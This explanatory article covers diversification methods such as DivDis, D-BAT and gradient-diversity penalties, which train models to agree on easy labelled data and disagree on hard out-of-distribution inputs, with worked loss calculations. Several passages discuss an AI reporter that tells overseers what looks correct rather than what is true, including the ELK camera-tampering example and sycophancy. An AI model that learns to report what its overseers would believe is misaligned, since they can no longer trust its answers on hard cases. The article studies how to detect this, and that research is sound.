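# Training diverse hypotheses to expose disagreement on hard out-of-distribution cases

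## Why can easy labelled data leave the answers on hard cases open?

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that people have labelled so that it can label new inputs. Often several rules fit the known labels equally well but give different answers on new inputs. Ordinary training finds only one of these rules. Diversification is a group of methods for finding some of the others. The researcher trains several hypotheses, fits each to the known labels, and adds a term to the training objective that favours different answers on unlabelled inputs. A hypothesis here is a trained model, or one output head of a model (a final layer that makes its own predictions from features the heads share), treated as a rule for labelling every input.

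The methods are of most interest where people can label easy items reliably but hard items poorly or not at all. If the hypotheses agree on the easy items but disagree on a hard one, the disagreement may indicate that the easy labels did not determine the hard item's answer. The central question about these methods is how reliable that indication is.

### Source data, target data and underspecification

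The labelled examples are the source data, and the unlabelled inputs on which people will use the model are the target data. A distribution shift is a difference between the two in which kinds of input that are rare or missing in the source data are common in the target data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced the diversification method DivDis, describes a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show a thin drain that doctors have put in to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain. It will then do well on images like the source data but badly on images of patients who have not been treated yet, who are the patients for whom a diagnosis matters.

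D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. One of their examples is a model that forecasts an epidemic. Infections grow exponentially in the early weeks, and many combinations of transmission rate and length of illness produce the same early growth but forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

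Lee and colleagues make the idea formal with a near-optimal set. Let F be the collection of rules that the model can represent, and let L(f) be the error of a rule f on the source distribution. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is

F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

If L is the share of source inputs that a rule gets wrong, any two rules in the set differ on at most a 2ε share of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. A validation set from the source distribution therefore cannot separate them, however large it is. Something other than the labels, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the random seed, determines which rule training returns.

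The near-optimal set is usually enormous, and many of its members differ only on inputs that will never come up. Lee and colleagues therefore take an unlabelled target dataset D and count two rules f and g as the same if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. This reduces the set of functions to a finite set of possible labellings of D, with at most 2ⁿ members if there are n target inputs and two labels.

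Both versions are useful only if the near-optimal set contains the intended rule, meaning the labelling that the people who supplied the labels wanted the model to learn. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), which presents a related method called D-BAT, explicitly assumes that some rule is optimal on both the training data and the shifted data.

### Four quadrants of a square

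In a toy problem from the DivDis paper, inputs are points (x, y) in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on each axis. The source data fill only the top-left quadrant, labelled 0, and the bottom-right quadrant, labelled 1. The target data fill the whole square. Both "left or right" (0 if x is negative, 1 if x is positive) and "up or down" (0 if y is positive, 1 if y is negative) fit every source label.

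| Quadrant | Source label | "Left or right" | "Up or down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | none | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | none | 0 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues chose "left or right" as the intended rule, but the source data don't show this, and a million more points from the same two quadrants wouldn't either. The rules conflict on half of the target data. Other rules also fit the source labels. Any straight line through the centre from the bottom left quadrant to the top right one, such as the diagonal y = x, separates the labels perfectly, and so do countless curves.

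The coarser set contains fewer rules. Suppose the target dataset has just four points, one at the centre of each quadrant. All lines steeper than the diagonal count as one rule, because they label the four points exactly as "left or right" does. Shallower lines all count as "up or down". The diagonal runs through both disputed points. Curved boundaries add two more possibilities, in which the disputed points share a label. With more target points, the classes become finer.

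Vertical position in this problem is a complete spurious correlation, meaning an unintended feature that predicts the source labels perfectly but not the target labels. The correlation in the X-ray case is incomplete, because some patients in the data have the disease and no drain. Researchers can give such exceptions extra weight in training. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, report that most earlier work on spurious correlations used similar methods. They describe the correct generalisation under a complete correlation as "fundamentally underspecified", because there are no exceptions to reweight.

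### Easy answers and hard answers

The points could instead be short answers to questions, each marked correct or incorrect by a labeller. The source data contain only easy questions, which the labeller can check, so two rules fit the marks: "is correct" and "looks correct to the labeller". On hard questions, an answer can look right but be wrong, or look wrong but be right. These two cases are the quadrants without source labels if horizontal position in the square represents whether an answer is correct and vertical position represents how it looks. A model would get the same score on the easy questions whichever rule it had learned.

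Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem in a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a room that people watch through a camera, and an extra output head, the "reporter", answers questions about the room. People train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the underlying model has inferred about the room, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers on every training scene, so they have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues find it unclear which one gradient descent (the standard way of training a network) would reach. The two reporters give different answers once someone tampers with the camera in a way that no viewer could notice.

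Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy giving feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. The theorem leaves open how often such training does produce one.

The available evidence suggests that models trained on easy data often do well on hard cases. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy data recovered 70–100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and models trained on hard data, though the benefit may start to fall when training and test items are far apart in difficulty. However, they could only score items with reliable labels, and the worry is about items without them. Results on chess were less encouraging.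 In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy puzzles shifted towards doing well on easy puzzles and underperformed on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes the question of whether easy training data is enough for hard cases as an ongoing debate.

Easy labels do settle the hard cases under some conditions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows, for a linear model of human feedback, that the ambiguity vanishes if the items people understand vary enough in the features that matter. The square lacks this variety because no source point has x and y of the same sign.

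All of this assumes that the labels on the easy items are correct. If labellers make consistent mistakes there, "looks correct to the labeller" fits the source data better than "is correct", and the intended rule may drop out of the near-optimal set. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, give sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, as a case where flawed feedback favours a simple but unwanted rule. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failures, in which the best-fitting rule is wrong, from underspecification.

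### Why one trained model gives no warning

Within the near-optimal set, training tends to favour networks that rely on the simplest feature that fits the labels, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with images that showed a handwritten zero or one from MNIST above a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the training data, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either part was enough to predict the label. After training, they shuffled one part at random across the test images, which broke its link with the label. When they shuffled the photographs, four standard image networks kept a perfect score of 1.00 for telling the classes apart. When they shuffled the digits, the same networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. The photographs were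 not too difficult to learn from, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on cars and trucks alone.

A network like this is no less confident when its inputs conflict. Given a zero above a truck, it answers from the digit, and its output doesn't show that another rule, equally accurate on the training data, would have answered differently. Language models can also fit the same training data using different features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists memorised phrases, sentence templates, stylistic cues and topic among the features that can predict a single training example, and treats low loss as a sign that the model relies on the easiest of them.

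Simplicity bias has exceptions. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) found that networks relied on a simple linear feature alone only when it lay along certain directions in the input space. More data can also help. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the better fit to the data outweighs the extra length needed to describe a more complex rule. Under a complete spurious correlation, though, the complex feature fits no better, so their account implies that the learner should keep the shortcut at any sample size.

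In the square, the bias leads ordinary training to the simplest fit, the diagonal, which is an unintended compromise between the two rules in the table. Daniels and colleagues explain that the default boundary stays as far as possible from the source points, so it cuts through the regions where the candidate rules disagree. If "left or right" is the intended rule, the diagonal correctly labels every point in the two source quadrants and half the points in the other two, for 75% overall.

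The networks in a deep ensemble share the bias, so comparing them does not remedy it. They are trained on the same data with the same procedure from different random starting points, and no term in the loss rewards difference. Lee and colleagues extended their toy problem to three input dimensions and trained sets of two, three and five hypotheses, once independently and once with DivDis. For each hypothesis, they computed the correlation between each input dimension and the prediction, scaled the three correlations to sum to one, and plotted them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent reliance on a single dimension. The independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three inputs, while the DivDis hypotheses lay much closer to the corners. Even the five independent models had in effect learned one rule, so their agreement on a target point was not evidence that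 the source labels determined its answer.

Shah and colleagues found that independently trained networks did settle on different features when all the features in their data were equally simple. Combining ten of these networks raised accuracy by roughly 20% from about 75%. When one feature was simpler than the rest, though noisy, every network relied on it and they all misclassified the same items, so an ensemble of ten was no better than a single network. The inputs in the three-dimensional toy problem also seem to have been equally simple, yet the models did not settle on different solutions. This is probably because a slanted boundary that uses all three inputs is as simple as a boundary that uses one, and it leaves a wider gap between the classes. Each feature in Shah and colleagues' data needed a boundary of several pieces, so combining features would have required a more complicated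 boundary than using any one of them. The variety in a deep ensemble therefore depends on details of the problem that a user will not normally know.

### Three ways for an item to be hard

An item may be beyond the model's ability. For example, a model that can only draw straight lines cannot learn labels that follow a checkerboard, however much it trains. An item may instead be noisy, which means that its label is partly a matter of chance and even the best possible rule will sometimes miss it. A vague question that competent labellers answer differently is noisy. Or the labels may leave an item undecided, which means that it has a definite answer and the model could represent the right rule, but another rule fits the source data just as well. Every point in the top right quadrant is undecided, and diversification is meant to find such items.

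*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) draws a similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance in the labels, model uncertainty, which is the shortfall of the best rule the model can represent, and approximation uncertainty, which concerns how close the learned rule comes to that best one. Undecided items belong with approximation uncertainty, but more source data does not always resolve them. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss the idealised case of noise-free data, where the learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples so far. This set, called the version space, corresponds to a near-optimal set with no tolerance for error. It shrinks as examples accumulate, but under a complete spurious correlation, further source data eliminate neither "left or right" nor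 "up or down". A single correct label from the top right quadrant would eliminate one of them.

These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers usually treat each ensemble member's uncertainty as a measure of noise, and disagreement among members as a measure of what the data have not settled. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that this fails when the models are too weak for the task, because their lack of ability then looks like noise. Difficulty ratings are not much help in sorting the cases. Hase and colleagues found that several sensible measures, some based on people and some on models, identify different data as hardest, and Burns and colleagues warn that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models and vice versa. An item can also be too hard for every human labeller yet get the same answer from all the near-optimal rules. If the intended rule is one of them, the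 easy labels have settled that item.

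## How are models trained to agree on the labels and differ elsewhere?

The easy labels settle an item when the near-optimal rules all give it the same answer, so checking this requires comparing at least two of those rules. Two methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, train extra hypotheses to make this comparison possible. They use different measures of similarity between hypotheses, so they favour different pairs.

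### DivDis: heads that answer independently

A DivDis network has N output heads, and each head turns the shared features into a probability for every label. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments. Each training step computes a three-term objective on a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.

The first term, L_xent(f_i), is the usual cross-entropy loss of head i on the source batch. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the head gives to the correct label (all logarithms here are natural).

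The second term compares two heads on the target batch. Let p(a, b) be the share of target inputs that head i labels a and head j labels b, and let p_i(a) and p_j(b) be the overall shares that the two heads give to those labels. The mutual information between the heads is

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p_i(a) p_j(b) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. It is zero when the heads answer independently, and it grows as one head's answer becomes a better guide to the other's. Because the heads output probabilities, the code estimates p(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities at each input and averaging the products over the batch.

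A simpler term could have rewarded the heads for giving different labels. Lee and colleagues rejected this because one head could then rely on the same features as another and give the opposite label on every target input. Mutual information is as high when two heads always give opposite labels as when they always agree, since in both cases the second head's label can be predicted from the first's.

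Independence has a loophole of its own. A head that gives every target input the same label is independent of all the others, because its answer never varies. The third term discourages this:

L_reg(f_i) = Σ p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / p(a) ],

where p(a) is the share of target inputs that the researcher expects to have label a. The term is zero when the head's overall shares match the expected ones. If the researcher expects the target labels to be distributed like the source labels, the source shares will do, and Lee and colleagues found that the results were not very sensitive to this choice. The full objective is

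Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. In most experiments λ₁ was 10, though a language task needed 1,000, and the third term is optional.

A training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes two batches. In the toy problem with the square, the cross-entropy fell first, and at that point both heads resembled the rule that ordinary training finds. The mutual information fell later in training, as the heads moved towards rules based on different features.

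### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

D-BAT uses separate models and trains them one after another. Pagliardini and colleagues first train a model h₁ on the source labels in the ordinary way. They then train a second model, h₂, to minimise its loss on the source labels plus α times a penalty on the unlabelled inputs. For two labels, the penalty at an input is

A = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

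where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0 at that input, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. The justification for the penalty is a bound on the first model's error on the unlabelled inputs.

The formula doesn't require training the models one after the other. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both at once, but found it unstable. Joint training also tended to make both models more complicated than necessary and lose the solution that ordinary training would have found. The researchers wanted to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, and the simplest one may be right.

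Sequential training works less well when the first model does not rely on a single feature. Daniels and colleagues report that D-BAT performs poorly on datasets where no feature is much simpler than the rest, and the square helps to explain why. Ordinary training on the square finds the diagonal, so a flexible second model gets the lowest penalty by reversing the diagonal's answers throughout the two disputed quadrants. In the top right quadrant, the reversed answers match "left or right" above the diagonal and "up or down" below it. Both models therefore learn a mixture of the two rules that a person would recognise, rather than either rule alone.

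For more than two labels, Pagliardini and colleagues take the label y that one of the models considers most likely and merge all the others into "not y". The penalty becomes

−log [ p₁(y) (1 − p₂(y)) + (1 − p₁(y)) p₂(y) ].

If y is "cat", and the models give it probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the bracket is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the penalty is 0.416. The penalty doesn't depend on how the second model divides its remaining 0.9 among the other classes. The label y can come from either model, and both choices worked well in the experiments. In a larger ensemble, the penalty on each new model is an average over all the earlier ones.

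### Both losses on the square

Suppose the unlabelled data consist of 25 points in each quadrant and the first hypothesis is "left or right". If the second is "up or down", each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs in one quadrant. Every p(a, b) is then 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, so the mutual information is 0. If the second hypothesis is a copy of the first, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, on 50 points each. The mutual information is then 2 × 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.25) = log 2, or 0.693, which is the maximum for two labels. If the second hypothesis always gives the opposite answer to the first, only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur, and the mutual information is also 0.693.

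The D-BAT penalty is computed separately for each point. If both models give the same label a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the penalty is 1.715. If they each give a different label a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.198. If the second model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.693 whatever the first model outputs.

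The table compares five candidates for the second hypothesis. The "disputed" columns leave out the 50 unlabelled points in the two source quadrants. The mutual information figures are calculated for fully confident answers and the D-BAT figures for probabilities of 0.9, except where the hypothesis is undecided. The D-BAT figures are averages per point. The diagonal's figures are calculated as if it cut each disputed quadrant exactly in half.

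| Second hypothesis | Fits source labels | Mutual information, whole square | Mutual information, disputed | D-BAT, whole square | D-BAT, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left or right" again | yes | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.715 | 1.715 |
| Exact opposite of "left or right" | no | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| "Up or down" | yes | 0 | 0.693 | 0.957 | 0.198 |
| Diagonal | yes | 0.131 | 0 | 1.336 | 0.957 |
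| Undecided in the disputed quadrants | yes | 0.131 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.693 |

On the whole square, "up or down", the rule that DivDis is meant to find, has the lowest mutual information with "left or right". In the disputed quadrants alone, "up or down" always predicts the opposite of "left or right", so it has the highest possible mutual information with it, while the diagonal and the undecided hypothesis have none.

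Pagliardini and colleagues base a criticism of DivDis on this reversal. They fixed one classifier with a horizontal boundary, drew unlabelled points only from the disputed quadrants, and scored every straight boundary that fits the source labels as a possible partner. The vertical boundary disagreed most with the fixed classifier, but the diagonal had the least mutual information with it, so they concluded that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use". That conclusion is too broad, because Lee and colleagues' target data cover the whole square, where the vertical boundary also has the least mutual information. The criticism holds when the unlabelled data contain only disputed cases. The DivDis regulariser would not help there, because the diagonal gives each label to half the points.

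D-BAT has trouble when some unlabelled inputs resemble the source data, because the two parts of its objective conflict on those inputs. The penalty is lowest when the second model predicts the exact opposite of the first, and only the source labels rule that hypothesis out. If the first model is certain and correct on these inputs, and they are as common in the unlabelled data as in the labelled data, the second model minimises −log q − α log(1 − q), where q is the probability it gives to the correct label. The minimum is at q = 1 / (1 + α), which is 0.91 for α = 0.1 but only 0.5 for α = 1, where the penalty cancels out the effect of the labels.

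This agrees with what Pagliardini and colleagues found when they chose α, since smaller values worked better when the unlabelled data were close to the training data. Their values ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. They used the smallest for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection in which the training and test images come from different hospitals. They chose that value by measuring accuracy on labelled images from a further hospital, so a user whose hard items have no reliable labels could not tune α like this. DivDis may be easier to tune. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Lee and colleagues found that the weights that gave high accuracy on held-out source data tended to do so on the target data too.

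The D-BAT penalty is a sum over single inputs, so it is well defined on a small batch. Mutual information depends on the overall shares of the heads' predictions, which a small batch estimates poorly. In a batch of 16, the estimated mutual information between two confident, independent heads would average about 0.03 by chance. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that calculating mutual information requires all or most of the unlabelled data, but Lee and colleagues obtained their results with batch estimates.

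### What D-BAT's theorem assumes

Theorem 3.1 of the D-BAT paper describes a setting in which the penalty makes the second model use a different feature. Every input has two binary features, c and s, which could stand for colour and shape. In the source data, both features always equal the label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the unlabelled data, the two features always differ. If the first model has learned to predict the label from c alone, the second model that minimises the D-BAT objective predicts it from s alone.

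The proof checks each of the four possible inputs. When c = 1 and s = 0, the first model assigns probability 1 to label 1, so the penalty reduces to −log p₂(0), which is zero only if the second model assigns probability 1 to label 0. When c = 0 and s = 1, the same reasoning shows that the second model must predict label 1. The source labels require it to predict 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when both are 1. In all four cases, the second model's prediction equals s.

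The theorem depends on the unlabelled data containing new combinations of colour and shape, which Pagliardini and colleagues call "counterfactual correlations". If colour and shape matched in all the unlabelled inputs too, no rule could disagree with the first model there without contradicting the source labels. The proof also averages the penalty over only the two mixed combinations, so it applies to unlabelled data from the disputed quadrants of the square, not the whole square.

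Its setting also has only four possible inputs, so a second model that predicts from s is the same function as one that predicts from c on source inputs and reverses the answer on unlabelled ones. On real images the two differ. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera. A network could learn to recognise the camera, predict from colour on the source images, and reverse its answers on the others. It would satisfy both parts of the objective without learning anything about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when distinguishing unlabelled inputs from source inputs is easier than learning a second feature. They add that larger networks find such shortcuts more easily, and they used smaller values of α for those networks.

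The D-BAT experiments give some idea of how closely the unlabelled data must match the assumption. One task used digit-and-vehicle images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the unlabelled images paired digits with cars and trucks at random, the better of the two D-BAT models reached 73.3% accuracy on the photographs. When the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats, it reached 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. In a similar task with pictures of coats and dresses, accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 89.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed other clothes. Unlabelled data without the intended feature can therefore still help, but how much depends on the task.

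### Making models use different inputs

DivDis and D-BAT compare the labels that hypotheses give. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare the parts of the input that the hypotheses use. They rely on the input gradient, a list of how fast a model's output changes as each part of the input changes. If h is an input, or the features that a shared network extracts from it, and g_i(h) is the score that model i gives to its top label, the similarity of models i and j at h is the dot product

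δ_ij(h) = ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h).

The objective is the sum of the models' ordinary classification losses plus λ times the sum of δ_ij over all pairs of models and all training points.

In the square, if "left or right" uses x as its score for label 1 and "up or down" uses −y, their gradients at a source point with label 1 are (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the dot product is 0. Two copies of either rule have a dot product of 1. The diagonal, with a gradient of the same length, has a dot product of 0.707 with each rule. Any straight boundary that fits the source labels has a gradient that points between those of the two rules, so no pair of these boundaries can have a dot product below 0. The penalty therefore favours the same pair as DivDis does on the whole square, without using any points from the disputed quadrants.

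Models with different input gradients give different answers away from the training data. Near a training point, a model's output is roughly its output at that point plus the gradient times the displacement. Because the models are trained on the same labels, their outputs at the training point are nearly the same, so the difference between them nearby comes mainly from their gradients and grows with distance.

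A researcher can therefore train the models before seeing any target data, but the models may differ in ways that don't affect their predictions on the target inputs. DivDis and D-BAT address this by training the models to disagree on the target inputs themselves. In the easy-to-hard setting, however, those inputs are the hard items, and flexible enough networks could learn to disagree about nearly any of them.

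Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on collages of four small images: an MNIST digit, an SVHN house number, a Fashion-MNIST item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Any one of the four was enough to predict the training label. Lee and colleagues later ran DivDis on the same task and on a version with images of twice the width and height. The table gives the accuracy of the best model or head in each collection when only one part of the collage predicts the label, where guessing would give 50%.

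| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per part, trained with the other parts randomised | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, larger images | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
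| DivDis, 4 heads, larger images | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit, whereas with the gradient penalty, each of the other parts had some models that relied on it. The gradient penalty needed many models to do this well, and it failed on the larger images. Lee and colleagues attribute that failure to the number of input dimensions, which affects a penalty on inputs more than a penalty on outputs. They also found that the gradient penalty failed when the models shared most of their weights. DivDis had one advantage in the comparison, since it used unlabelled collages in which the four parts varied independently, while the gradient method had no unlabelled data.

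Pagliardini and colleagues tried the gradient penalty with only two classifiers, on images that joined two handwritten digits. Depending on the settings, the classifiers either lost accuracy or barely used the harder digit. They explain that the gradients of two networks can be at right angles in many ways while still carrying the same information. Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that a collection will include a robust model. A model may mix robust features with spurious ones if there are too few models, and several may each learn only part of the robust solution if there are too many.

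Models that use different features may still give the same answers. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a search for accurate models that base their predictions on different human-readable concepts. In one example, five models all recognised beavers, but each relied on a different mixture of physical traits, behaviour and surroundings. This variety is useful for explaining predictions, but it flags a hard item only if it leads the models to label that item differently.

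### Loss functions from 2025 and 2026

ACE, a recent method from Daniels and colleagues, trains its heads to disagree confidently, but only on a chosen share of the target inputs, those where they already disagree most.

Some existing penalties can produce less disagreement than they should. The ideal objective would count disagreements on the target data and subtract errors on the source data, but a count has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two published substitutes are flawed when there are more than two labels. Even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, a model that minimises either substitute perfectly can fail to maximise the ideal objective. This happens on inputs that are somewhat more common in the target data than in the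 source data, after weighting, where the ideal objective favours disagreement but the substitutes can still favour agreement.

One of the two losses comes from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). It averages −log p(c) over every label c except y, the label to avoid, which encourages a model to spread its probability evenly over the other labels. Suppose the labels are cat, dog and horse, and the first model answers "cat". A second model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.96 and the other labels 0.02 each clearly disagrees, but its loss is 1.976, higher than the 1.099 for a model that gives all three labels the same probability. Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − p(y)) instead and prove that it passes their test. In this example, their loss is 0.020 for the confident disagreement and 0.405 for the even split.

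With two labels, D-BAT's loss and the new loss are identical. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's penalty has no such proof, but they do not show that it fails. When D-BAT's first model is certain of its label y, the many-label penalty reduces to −log(1 − p₂(y)), which is the new loss. Any shortfall must therefore come from inputs on which the first model is unsure.

In practice, the new loss found at least as much disagreement as the second of the older losses, by Rosenfeld and Garg, in almost 80% of 130 combinations of image model and distribution shift. Marchant and colleagues also used it to detect harmful shifts in heart disease records with five levels of severity. With ten target records per test, it raised the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.821 to 0.908. However, this test applies to a whole sample of records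 and does not pick out individual ones.

A second line of work changes the source of the inputs on which models are trained to disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues had already tried generating these inputs by searching near each training point for a small change that made two models disagree. This worked in two dimensions but not for images, because changes too small to matter to a person can alter a deep network's answer. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses a cruder change, blurring each image with 30% probability during training. The heads learn the correct labels of the clean images, while an extra term encourages them to differ on the blurred ones. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) seeks disagreement on hard training examples instead of a separate unlabelled set. Neither of these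 last two methods needs target data, but the heads learn to differ on blurred or difficult source images, which may not bring out the rules that conflict on the target data.

*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) addresses unlabelled data that include outliers, meaning items from classes that the labels do not cover. Several heads train partly on their own predictions for the unlabelled data, and a diversity term gives each head a different bias. The method then treats items on which the heads disagree as likely outliers. However, the heads can also disagree on undecided items, whose correct labels are among those the heads have learned, so a user cannot tell from disagreement alone whether an item is an outlier or undecided.

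*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) also searches for different hypotheses, but without gradient training. It adds layers to a trained network that rescale and shift its internal features, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust these layers and find variants that match the original network's accuracy but make different predictions. The paper tests the method on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs. Because the search does not change the original weights, it can only recombine features that the original network has learned. If simplicity bias kept the intended feature out of that network, the search is unlikely to recover it.

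## How often should the hypotheses disagree?

The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which the competing rules disagree. In the square, it is one half, because "left or right" and "up or down" conflict on half of the target data. Users will rarely know the mix rate in advance. Among a thousand answers to hard questions, the rules "is correct" and "looks correct to the labeller" might conflict on 20 or on 700. But the DivDis and D-BAT losses are lowest only at particular amounts of disagreement, so using either method means implicitly assuming a mix rate.

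*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the "spurious ratio" instead of the mix rate. The spurious ratio is the share of inputs on which the intended and unintended rules agree, so it equals one minus the mix rate. The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues is a different quantity that describes the source data. It runs from 0 for a complete spurious correlation to 1 for source data distributed like the target data.

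### Ten disputed points in a hundred

Suppose the target data are 100 points, with 45 in each source quadrant and only five in each disputed quadrant. The mix rate is 0.1. "Left or right" and "up or down" both answer 0 on 45 points and both answer 1 on another 45, and each of the two conflicting pairs of answers occurs on five points. Their mutual information is

2 × 0.45 × log(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

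The correct pair of rules no longer has the lowest mutual information. Mutual information is zero only when the two hypotheses' answers are independent, and if each hypothesis uses both labels equally often, independent answers disagree on 50 of the 100 points. Only ten points are in dispute, so at least 40 of those disagreements would be on points whose answers the source labels settle. The D-BAT penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on all 100 points, including the 90 settled ones.

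The source labels counteract this pressure but don't remove it. Suppose the first hypothesis classifies points by "left or right" with full confidence, and the second contradicts it in the disputed quadrants. Let q be the probability that the second hypothesis assigns to the correct label in the source quadrants, on both labelled and unlabelled points. The sum of the source loss and the weighted mutual information is lowest at q = 0.87 when the weight is 1, and at q = 0.61 when the weight is 10. For D-BAT, the earlier formula for q becomes 1 / (1 + 0.9α), because only 90% of the target points lie in the source quadrants. In each case the second hypothesis becomes less sure of answers it could have learned perfectly. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a push for disagreement can force the second model into errors when the first one generalises well.

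Strictly limiting the hypotheses would prevent this. If the model could use only straight lines through the centre and had to fit every source label, "up or down" would be the best partner for "left or right" under both losses, because no other permitted line disagrees with "left or right" on more of the 100 points. But neural networks are more flexible, and the methods penalise source errors rather than forbid them.

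### Benoit and colleagues' test of the two losses

Benoit and colleagues studied the square at mix rates from 0.5 to 1. They allowed only straight boundaries through the centre, took "left or right" as the intended rule, and assumed that ordinary training finds "up or down" first. They made a sequential version of DivDis, which trains the second hypothesis after the first, as D-BAT does, so that they could compare the losses on equal terms. Proposition 1 gives the second hypothesis that each loss favours.

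| Mix rate of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rules always conflict) | "Left or right", the intended rule | The diagonal |
| 0.5 (the rules conflict half the time) | The exact opposite of "up or down" | "Left or right", the intended rule |

When the mix rate m is 1, the DivDis boundary is the diagonal, which matches Pagliardini and colleagues' example of mutual information favouring the diagonal. As m falls to 0.5, the boundary gradually turns to the vertical. The proof gives its angle from the vertical as arctan((2m − 1) / m). At a mix rate of 0.75, the angle is 33.7 degrees, and the boundary mislabels a third of the disputed points.

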